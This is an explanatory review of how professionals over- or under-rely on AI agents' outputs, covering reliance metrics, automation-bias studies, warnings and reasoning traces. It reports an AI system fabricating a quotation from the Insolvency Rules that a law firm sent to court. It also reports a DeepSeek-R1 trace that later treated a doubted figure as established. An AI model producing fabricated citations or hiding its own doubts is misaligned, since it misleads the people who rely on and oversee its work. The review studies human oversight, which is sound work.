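# What professionals need to see of an AI agent's work to trust or overrule it

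## Appropriate reliance and how it is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search, code or a web browser, to produce finished work such as a legal memo, a proposed diagnosis or a financial model. The professional who receives this work is still responsible for it but has not seen most of how it was done. They must decide whether to accept, correct or discard it, usually in much less time than it would take to redo. Researchers call the aim *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

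In March 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons asked the High Court in London for a routine order transferring an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement. The judge asked what power the court had to release an outgoing liquidator from liability. A junior lawyer researched the point with the firm's internal AI system, and the firm replied with a supposed quotation from rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules granting that power. The judge's ruling, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), recounts how the judge looked up the rule on the government's legislation website and in a practitioner text, then searched the Insolvency Rules for the quoted phrases, which do not appear there. The firm's second letter, also produced by AI, tried to explain the first and was wrong too.

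The Law Society of Ireland's *Pinsents’ botched AI use sparks dependency alarm* reports that senior colleagues checked and signed off both letters without knowing how the junior lawyer had used AI. The AI output came with a warning to verify the material against more reputable legal sources, according to City AM's *Top City law firm slammed for ‘misleading’ AI letters sent to court*. The junior lawyer went ahead despite the warning. The seniors had only fluent text in the style of an insolvency rule. Published accounts do not make clear how many steps the AI system took, but the seniors were in the same position as anyone who receives an agent's finished work.

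### Terms

*Process information* is anything a person sees about how an output was produced. A *reasoning trace* is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, which a product may show in full or in summary. An *action log* is the record of what an agent did, including its tool calls and what the tools returned. Process information also includes citations, intermediate results, and stated assumptions or doubts. A *disclosure* is process information that developers design or train the agent itself to report. Any of these accounts may be inaccurate, and *faithfulness* is how closely an account matches the way the output was actually produced.

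*Overload* occurs when a person receives more information than they can weigh in the time they have, so that new items crowd out useful ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, notes that complex tasks increase overload, and that people without expertise rely more on AI advice as a task gets harder.

*Trust* is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the system's output. One can easily occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. A client may also trust an adviser in general but see that one recommendation is mistaken.

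*Over-reliance* means accepting an agent's wrong output, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its correct output. A common cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the advice.

### Why trust scores and agreement rates fall short

A trust questionnaire measures trust in the system as a whole, but a professional has to decide whether to rely on each output. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust and reliance questionnaire correlated moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), leaving about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Participants who drew more on the underlying evidence reported lower reliance on the AI. A disclosure that leads people to use the evidence could therefore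 look like a failure on a trust scale.

A tighter link between trust and following advice would not solve the problem, because following advice is good only when the advice is right. In Schemmer and colleagues' model of their own data, higher trust was associated with accepting correct advice more often and resisting incorrect advice less often, so a rise in trust can accompany either better or worse decisions.

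Behavioural counts look more solid, but the usual ones share the defect. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the standard formulas:

- Agreement fraction = decisions that match the system's ÷ all decisions
- Switch fraction = decisions the person switched to match the system ÷ decisions on which the person at first disagreed

Neither formula accounts for whether the system was right. For example, two analysts each review 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. One analyst accepts exactly those 80. The other accepts 80 at random, on average 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Both have an agreement fraction of 80%, but the first makes 100 correct decisions and the second makes 68 on average (64 right recommendations accepted and 4 wrong ones rejected).

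Final accuracy does separate these two analysts, and 16 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis report it. It is the share of all decisions in which a person either accepts a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows formally that this measure has a subtler weakness, which is that if the system is right more often than not, accuracy rises whenever people simply follow it more. With a system that is right 80% of the time, someone who accepts half of its recommendations at random ends up with 50% accuracy, and someone who accepts 90% at random ends up with 74%, despite being no better at telling good recommendations from bad.

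*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result close to this pattern. Adding natural-language explanations to AI advice raised a pooled score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but it did not improve participants' discernment between right and wrong advice. The explanations raised adherence by about as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right, and participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

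*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two losses that such scores combine: the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the loss from failing to distinguish the cases where people should follow it from those where they shouldn't. An instruction to "trust it more" might reduce the first loss. To be worth showing, information about the AI's process has to reduce the second.

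### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues proposed separate measures for over-reliance and under-reliance. A person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. The measures count only cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differed and one of them was right.

**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right

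**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept their answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agree, because these don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. A perfect reader would score 100% on both. Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 100% on RAIR and zero on RSR, as would be expected with complete automation bias. Someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse.

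In the experiment that introduced the measures, 200 people recruited online each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. RAIR was 29.6% in the first group and 38.9% in the second, a borderline statistically significant difference. RSR (71.9% and 69.5%) and trust (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale) hardly differed, so a researcher using only the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting had no effect. People are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, however, and the size of the effect may not carry over to experts working in their own field.

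Other disclosures raise RAIR but lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several kinds of explanation. Those that included examples led to a RAIR 0.3 to 32.9% higher than those that only listed influential features, and an RSR 1.0 to 24.6% lower than no explanation.

### A hundred cases

How much such a trade matters depends on which questions the professional and the agent each get right. Suppose they each answer the same 100 questions alone. Both are right on 60, only the professional on 10, only the agent on 20, and neither on 10. The professional scores 70 and the agent 80.

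Suppose the professional now sees the agent's answers, with a RAIR of 75% and an RSR of 40%, and nothing changes where both were right or both were wrong. The professional accepts 15 of the agent's 20 corrections and keeps 4 of the 10 correct answers that the agent disputes. Final accuracy is 60 + 15 + 4 = 79.

The agent's developers then add a disclosure, perhaps a confident explanation, and RAIR rises to 90% while RSR falls to 20%.

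| Who would be right alone | Cases | Right at the end, without the disclosure | Right at the end, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the professional | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Only the agent | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 80 |

Accuracy has risen by one point, so the disclosure would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But the professional's resistance to bad advice has halved, and they now abandon 8 correct answers on the agent's advice, up from 6. The pair scores 80, the same as the agent working alone, so the professional's hours have added nothing to accuracy.

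Schemmer and colleagues give the general condition for the pair to beat the agent alone:

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

IA is the number of cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong, and CA is the number in which the person was wrong and the advice was right. The left side counts the cases in which the person correctly overrules the agent, and the right side counts those in which the person wrongly rejects its advice. Without the disclosure, the left side is 4 and the right side is 5. With it, both are 2. If the disclosure had left RAIR at 75% and raised RSR to 80%, the left side would have been 8, the right side 5, and final accuracy 83.

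Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. A doctor who drops a correct diagnosis of cancer on an agent's advice has done more harm than one who misses a chance to correct a minor error, but a total of 80 doesn't show which mistake occurred. RAIR and RSR at least count the two kinds of mistake separately. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that dermatologists working with a retrieval agent scored 64.3% on RAIR and 64.6% on RSR.

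### Limits of the measures

RAIR and RSR can be calculated only if the person gives an answer before seeing the AI's, which often doesn't happen in ordinary work. A partner who opens an agent's 20-page memo has not written their own first. Schoeffer and colleagues make this objection to the two-step design, which 20 of the 22 studies in the 2026 review use. Schemmer and colleagues concede that answering first changes the task itself. It can reduce over-reliance, and it can anchor people to their initial view. RSR figures from such experiments may therefore be higher than they would be in an office, where people see the agent's version first.

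Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured something closer to that situation. They chose problems that most participants could not solve and asked them only whether the AI's answer was correct. Their measure, *false trust*, is the share of answers a person accepted that were wrong. It doesn't require participants to give their own answer first, but, as the researchers point out, a person who rejects everything has no false trust. It must therefore be reported with the share of right answers the person accepted. Where an experiment does not report RAIR and RSR, the figures to look for are the separate acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs.

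Another gap is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, which about half of the studies list as a limitation. Lay people may miss errors that a specialist would see at once. They may also be less confident than a specialist about overruling a machine, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

### When a disclosure carries information

A disclosure helps a person tell right work from wrong only if it looks different when the work is wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies this.

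Suppose that 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong, and that the agent attaches a warning to 60% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. Among 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and 60 of those carry a warning. The other 900 are right and 90 of those carry one. So there are 150 warnings, and 60 of them sit on wrong work:

P(wrong | warning) = (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40%

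The chance that an output is wrong is 10% overall, 40% if it has a warning, and 4.7% if it doesn't (40 of 850 outputs).

If the warning also appears on 60% of right outputs, the same sum gives 60 ÷ 600, or 10%, which is the error rate the reader started with. A sign that is equally common in right and wrong work doesn't help the reader tell them apart, however prominent or honest it looks. If the AI system at Pinsent Masons attached its advice to verify to every answer, that advice was true and useful as a general instruction, but it gave the junior lawyer no reason to doubt this answer more than any other. A fluent explanation is equally unhelpful if a model can produce it as well for a wrong answer as for a right one. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative, because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct.

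The result also depends on how often the agent errs. If 1% of outputs are wrong and the warning's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, a warned output is wrong 5.7% of the time. People who review a very reliable agent's work will therefore see mostly false alarms, and they may learn to ignore the warnings.

Bayes' rule describes an ideal reader. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the amount it could reduce a person's expected loss if that person used it optimally. This value is never negative, because an ideal reader can ignore the signal. Real readers misinterpret signals, and the RSR losses with example-based explanations described above may be an example. A disclosure must therefore differ between right and wrong work, and people must respond to that difference. Only an experiment with people can show whether they do.

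*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) judges explanations by whether they improve decisions, and treats an explanation as something computed from the model's input and its prediction. An ideal reader who already had both would therefore learn nothing new from the explanation, so it can only help people who would otherwise have missed something. An action log, by contrast, contains facts the professional did not have, such as what a database returned at the fourth step, and these may flatly contradict the agent's conclusion.

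### When a check is worth its cost

Even a good warning only tells the professional where to look. Looking takes time, and a simple rule covers when to spend it. Check an output when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the output is wrong given everything on show, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the loss from letting the error through, and c is the cost of the check. If checking sometimes leads people to overturn right work, the expected harm from that belongs in c as well.

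Suppose a check takes one hour and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error takes 20 hours to repair. Checking saves time on average when the probability of error, p, is above 1 ÷ (0.8 × 20), or 6.25%. Without warnings, every output has a 10% chance of error, so the professional should check all of them. With the informative warning from the Bayes example, the chance of error is 40% for outputs with a warning and 4.7% for the rest, so the professional should check only those with a warning.

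Checking all 1,000 outputs takes 1,000 hours and misses 20 errors. Each uncaught error adds 20 hours, so the total is 1,400 hours. Checking only the 150 outputs with warnings misses 52 errors but lowers the total to 1,190 hours. Checking nothing raises it to 2,000. If an uncaught error added 200 hours instead of 20, checking would save time whenever the chance of an error was above about 0.6%, and the professional should check every output, even those without warnings. A misquoted rule in a letter to a court is an error of this more serious kind.

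People seem to make a rough version of this calculation without being told to. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of thinking against its likely benefit, and over-rely less when a correct answer is worth much more to them. They contrast an email to a boss, where a mistake could matter a lot, with the mood of a tweet, where little depends on the answer. So a disclosure can help by lowering c, even if p stays the same until the reader acts on it. A link from the Pinsent Masons letter to the real rule 12.37(5) would have looked no different from a link in a sound letter, but a senior lawyer who opened it would have found a rule about who may apply to replace an administrator. A 40-page log with the same rule on page 31 would have contained the same fact but made it harder to find, which is how overload leads people to leave a full record unread.

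## How professionals misjudge AI advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as when a radiologist calls a healthy woman back for tests because software marked her scan as suspicious. An *omission error* is failing to act because no advice came, as when the radiologist misses a tumour that the software didn't mark. Professionals also rely on advice too little, which is called under-reliance.

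Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, recounts that autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because imperfect automated guidance made people complacent and impaired their decisions. Skitka and colleagues argued that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other evidence or to think hard about the evidence they have. *Black Box Warning* also cites a medical example, in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

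### Acting on wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. A purported AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
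|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mainly helped readers resist wrong suggestions. Even the very experienced readers misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But the radiologists never read without a suggestion, so some of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may be because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder.

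In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI. The 457 clinicians, from hospitals in 13 US states, read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with an AI model's predictions, three of them standard and three systematically biased. Compared with diagnosis without AI, accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with standard predictions and explanations, and 11.3 points lower with biased predictions. The visual explanations, based on the patient's images, did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy caused by biased predictions.

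Biased advice lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as standard advice raised it. If both effects held elsewhere, the AI would lower accuracy overall once more than about 28% of its predictions were biased (4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 11.3)).

Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. They put the right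 diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others.

These averages cover all six cases. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The comparison group received error-free advice, so the trial measures how much worse physicians scored with bad advice than with good advice. Physicians with no AI might have scored below both groups.

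### Missing what the AI missed

Omission errors seem to begin with where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that a scan was clear. The radiologists also fixated on these cases less often and for less time, which fits the idea that they relied on the AI's cue instead of searching for themselves.

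Such errors are harder to catch in an agent's finished work. A tumour the AI fails to mark is still on the scan, where a careful radiologist can find it. But if an agent lists only six of the seven relevant clauses in a contract, a lawyer who reads only the list cannot find the seventh, however carefully they read.

### How often experts abandon a right answer

Some people who are wrong after wrong advice would have been wrong anyway, so low accuracy doesn't show how many changed their minds. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted the changes directly in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and again at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing.

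Across 560 assisted estimates, the experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. The study's headline automation bias rate of about 7% is those 38 cases as a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases in which a correct expert received wrong advice. But experts' visual estimates vary, and some of the 38 might have changed on a second look without any AI.

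Without a time limit, the experts' average error nevertheless fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. But at the threshold that matters for sequencing, more of the switches towards the AI were harmful than helpful.

### Rejecting sound advice

Rosbach and colleagues also observed that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the AI was right. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed four medical experiments and found that this reluctance was the larger problem. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the samples they describe add up to 314 people.

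Their measure of automation bias compares the cases in which wrong advice misled clinicians with those in which they resisted it:

Automation bias = [m ÷ (N − m)] ÷ [k ÷ (N − k)]

Here m is the number of decisions in which a clinician gave up a right answer for wrong advice, k is the number in which a clinician kept a right answer despite wrong advice, and N is the total number of decisions. A value above 1 means that clinicians yielded to wrong advice more often than they resisted it. A parallel measure, *self-anchoring bias*, compares how often clinicians who were wrong rejected correct advice with how often they accepted it.

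| Task | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| All | | | 0.19 | 2.00 |

When the counts are small relative to N, these values are close to simple ratios and convert roughly into the measures from the previous section. Across all four experiments, clinicians kept a correct answer despite wrong advice about 84% of the time (RSR), but switched from a wrong answer to follow correct advice only about a third of the time (RAIR). The endoscopy study supplied most of the decisions, so it dominates these totals.

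In all four experiments, clinicians were asked to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which tends to make people rely more on their own judgment. Dratsch's radiologists saw the AI's suggestion while grading. This difference may partly explain why the two sets of results differ.

The MRI radiologists rejected about seven correct suggestions for each one they accepted. Campagner and colleagues recommend an information campaign to make them more aware of the technology's potential. But the radiologists were 79% accurate alone, and the AI was 80% accurate. On a yes-or-no question, two judges of nearly equal accuracy are each right in about half of their disagreements. Persuading the radiologists to defer more often in general would therefore have improved their accuracy by almost nothing. To do better, they needed some way to tell which disagreements the AI was right about.

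The potential gain is larger when the AI is clearly stronger than its user. In the randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%, as Sánchez (2026) notes in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The scores don't show how much of the physicians' shortfall came from ignoring good answers and how much from asking poor questions.

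### A trial in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed evidence of under-reliance in ordinary work comes from Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year medical diploma, to work with or without an AI system in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities. The system, built on GPT-4o, automatically analysed the patient's record during the consultation. It gave advice and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor issues and red for critical concerns. Clinicians could ignore the advice.

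Family physicians later reviewed 1,000 outputs that carried a red alert. They rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered 716 of the decisions clinically unjustified.

Those totals set a lower limit on under-reliance. Of the 716 unjustified decisions, at most 195 fully accepted the advice, and at most 82 involved advice that the reviewers rated as neutral or worse. So in at least 439 cases, clinicians dropped some or all of a recommendation that was at least mostly safe and appropriate, and did so without good reason. A few may have had reasons they did not record, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

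Clinicians who had the system wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71), so they did not simply ignore it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven engagement with the system may have weakened any effect on patients. They also designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

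Clinicians in both studies seem to have had difficulty telling harmful AI advice from safe advice. General distrust of AI would explain the neglected alerts, but not the results of the earlier study, in 16 Kenyan clinics, which *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises. Reviewers in that study found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of the 115 appeared in the final notes. The two studies measured uptake differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, clinicians in similar settings let through more than half of the harmful advice and set aside much of the safe advice.

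### Workload and alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to warnings as they accumulate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as notifications repeated, and in which they responded less to computer prompts over a series of colonoscopies. Filtering alerts before they reach doctors can help, but it can also pass the work to someone else.

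One cause is the time each warning takes. Suppose an agent attaches a warning to 30 of the outputs a professional reviews in a week, each warning takes 10 minutes to investigate, and 3 turn out to be real problems. The professional spends five hours on warnings, or 100 minutes for every real problem found. Skipping a warning saves time and usually does no harm, so the professional can easily get into the habit and miss the three real problems.

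Fatigue also reduces the attention available for each alert. Sánchez notes that people can hold about four items in working memory, and that vigilance falls with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial had a median of 11 minutes per consultation, during which a red alert could prompt them to reconsider a plan they had already recorded. The trial did not vary the number of alerts, so it cannot show how much fatigue contributed to the low uptake.

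Time pressure can also make people rely more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues put a 10-second countdown on half of the images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), the experts' average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The experts abandoned right answers for wrong ones 19 times in 280 estimates in each condition, but with the countdown those wrong answers were further from the truth (27.8 percentage points off, against 19.4). Rosbach and colleagues also review earlier research, in which one study found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another found less.

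Professionals may misjudge AI advice because they favor whichever response is quicker. A pathologist saves effort by adopting the AI's number, while acting on an alert gives a clinician more work. If this is right, the same overworked professional would be too quick to accept an agent's finished memo and to dismiss its warnings.

### When errors are rare

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a professional would expect from a good agent. The AI's advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases, and researchers corrupted half of the recommendations in the trial of AI-trained physicians. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, the AI's list of possible diagnoses lacked the right one in 8 of 16 cases. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023)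 used a lower rate, 12 wrong results among 90 chest X-rays (13%). Reviewers in the Kenyan trial found only 4% of the red-alert outputs unsafe or inappropriate, and strong current agents may err even less often on routine work.

Researchers plant many errors because participants would otherwise have to review too many cases. The radiologists in Dratsch's study each saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms. If the AI had been wrong 2% of the time, each would have had to read about 600 mammograms to see as many.

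Vigilance research predicts that people who monitor for rare events become less attentive over time, and visual search research has found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are scarce. Breast screening combines both conditions. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show cancer. Of the cancers found between screening rounds, 16% to 27% had visible signs on an earlier scan. Rarity is probably one reason readers missed them, along with the subtlety of early signs and fatigue.

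Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, predicts a fall in detection even if attention never lapses. Suppose each output gives the reader some level of suspicion. Levels for right outputs follow a bell curve around 0, levels for wrong outputs follow one around s, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The reader who wants to minimise losses should flag an output when suspicion exceeds

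t = s ÷ 2 + (1 ÷ s) × ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (F ÷ M)]

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of a missed error and ln is the natural logarithm. As errors become rarer, p falls and the threshold rises. With s = 2, the reader is skilled enough to pick out the wrong output from a pair 92% of the time. If both mistakes cost the same, that reader's results would be:

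| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Right outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 30% | 72% | 8% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |

In 1,000 outputs, this reader misses about 85 of the 300 errors from an agent that is wrong 30% of the time, and about 17 of the 20 errors from one that is wrong 2% of the time. The more reliable agent causes less harm in total, but the reader catches a much smaller share of its errors.

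Higher stakes lower the threshold again. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the same reader should catch 71% of errors even when only 2% of outputs are wrong. The reader would also raise about five false alarms for each error found, which could produce alert fatigue over months of work.

Real readers don't know p and have to estimate it from experience. A lawyer who receives one memo each working day from an agent that errs 2% of the time will get a faulty one about every ten weeks, and will learn of the error only if someone notices it. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw only 10 correct suggestions before the errors began. Experiments with frequent errors therefore probably overstate how well professionals would catch a reliable agent's occasional mistakes. The lower stakes in experiments may have the opposite effect, since a lawyer has more reason to check a real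 court filing than a volunteer has to check a fictional case.

The best evidence from real work in which professionals look for something rare is more favourable to AI. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists may still have overlooked some cancers that the AI missed, but the extra cancers found outnumbered any missed this way.

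A warning could help by raising p only for the output it appears on. The example warning from the previous section appeared on 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. With an overall error rate of 2%, an output with this warning has an 11% chance of being wrong. If the warning is independent of the reader's own suspicion and both mistakes are again equally serious, the reader in the table would catch 48% of the errors that carry a warning. Detection across all errors would rise from 17% to 32%.

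*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning of this kind with 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone. However, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations, which made a warning far more credible than it would be with a reliable agent.

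## Reasoning traces and their summaries

A professional can learn from a warning that an answer may be wrong, but not where the mistake is. The model's reasoning trace might show where, but Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the raw trace.

A trace can contain information that the answer leaves out. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a question about baseball statistics. Early on, the model gave a figure and wrote "but I'm not sure". In later steps it treated the figure as established, although it had found no new evidence for it. Someone who saw only the final answer would not have known about the doubt.

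The argument that reasoning helps people judge answers has four premises:

1. The reader reads the reasoning.
2. The reader can follow it.
3. The reader would notice an error in it.
4. An error in the reasoning is a sign that the answer is wrong.

All four have to hold at once, so modest losses at each stage multiply. Suppose an agent gives 100 wrong answers, and 80 of the traces contain a visible error. If the reader reads 60% of those traces, can follow 80% of the ones they read, and notices the error in 60% of the ones they follow, they will catch about 23 of the 100 wrong answers (80 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6). These rates are invented, but experiments give some idea of the real ones.

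### Do people read the reasoning?

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI chatbot at least once per question, and the researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on only five. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The third saw a short summary of the reasoning with the answer.

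| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who saw the full trace did significantly worse than both other groups and overestimated their scores the most. The summary made no significant difference to accuracy. Both the full trace and the summary raised trust.

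The result for full traces has two confounds. GPT-5, which the other two groups used, does not expose its full reasoning, so the full-trace group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models scored the same on the ten questions, but their writing may have differed in clarity and style. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer. The researchers meant this to make people think for themselves first, but it may have had other effects, such as leading some people to skip the answer. The experiment therefore can't show that a full trace itself lowers accuracy. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone avoids both confounds, since both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button. In that comparison, the summary increased trust but did not improve accuracy.

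Participants also described how they used the chatbot. In the full-trace group, 35% treated it as their main source of answers, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% let the trace guide them through the problem. About 10% found the trace a burden, and some asked the model for something shorter. Only 21% worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's reasoning, which is how the argument for traces assumes people will use them. In the summary group, 29% did this.

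These descriptions don't show how much of each trace people read. Participants who saw the full trace spent 51 minutes on the study and those who saw the summary spent 59, compared with 43 for those who saw only the answer. But the participants who saw reasoning also had to answer extra questions about it, which took up some of the additional time.

### Fluency and false confidence

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which a person takes in information. People tend to mistake that ease for understanding. When an explanation is well organised and reads smoothly, readers may conclude that the reasoning is sound, or that they understand the problem, without testing either.

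Fernandes and colleagues think that fluency, or how easily people take in a text, helps explain why their participants overestimated their scores. Participants who saw reasoning found the chatbot more interesting and enjoyable, and those who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more, even at the same level of trust. In the researchers' statistical model, greater enjoyment accounts for roughly a fifth of the extra overestimation in the full-trace group. This support is indirect because the researchers used enjoyment as a stand-in for fluency, measured it after the task, and did not vary it experimentally.

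The three groups also made almost the same estimates of their own scores. Members of the full-trace group overestimated their scores more because they got more questions wrong, and seeing the trace didn't make them less confident.

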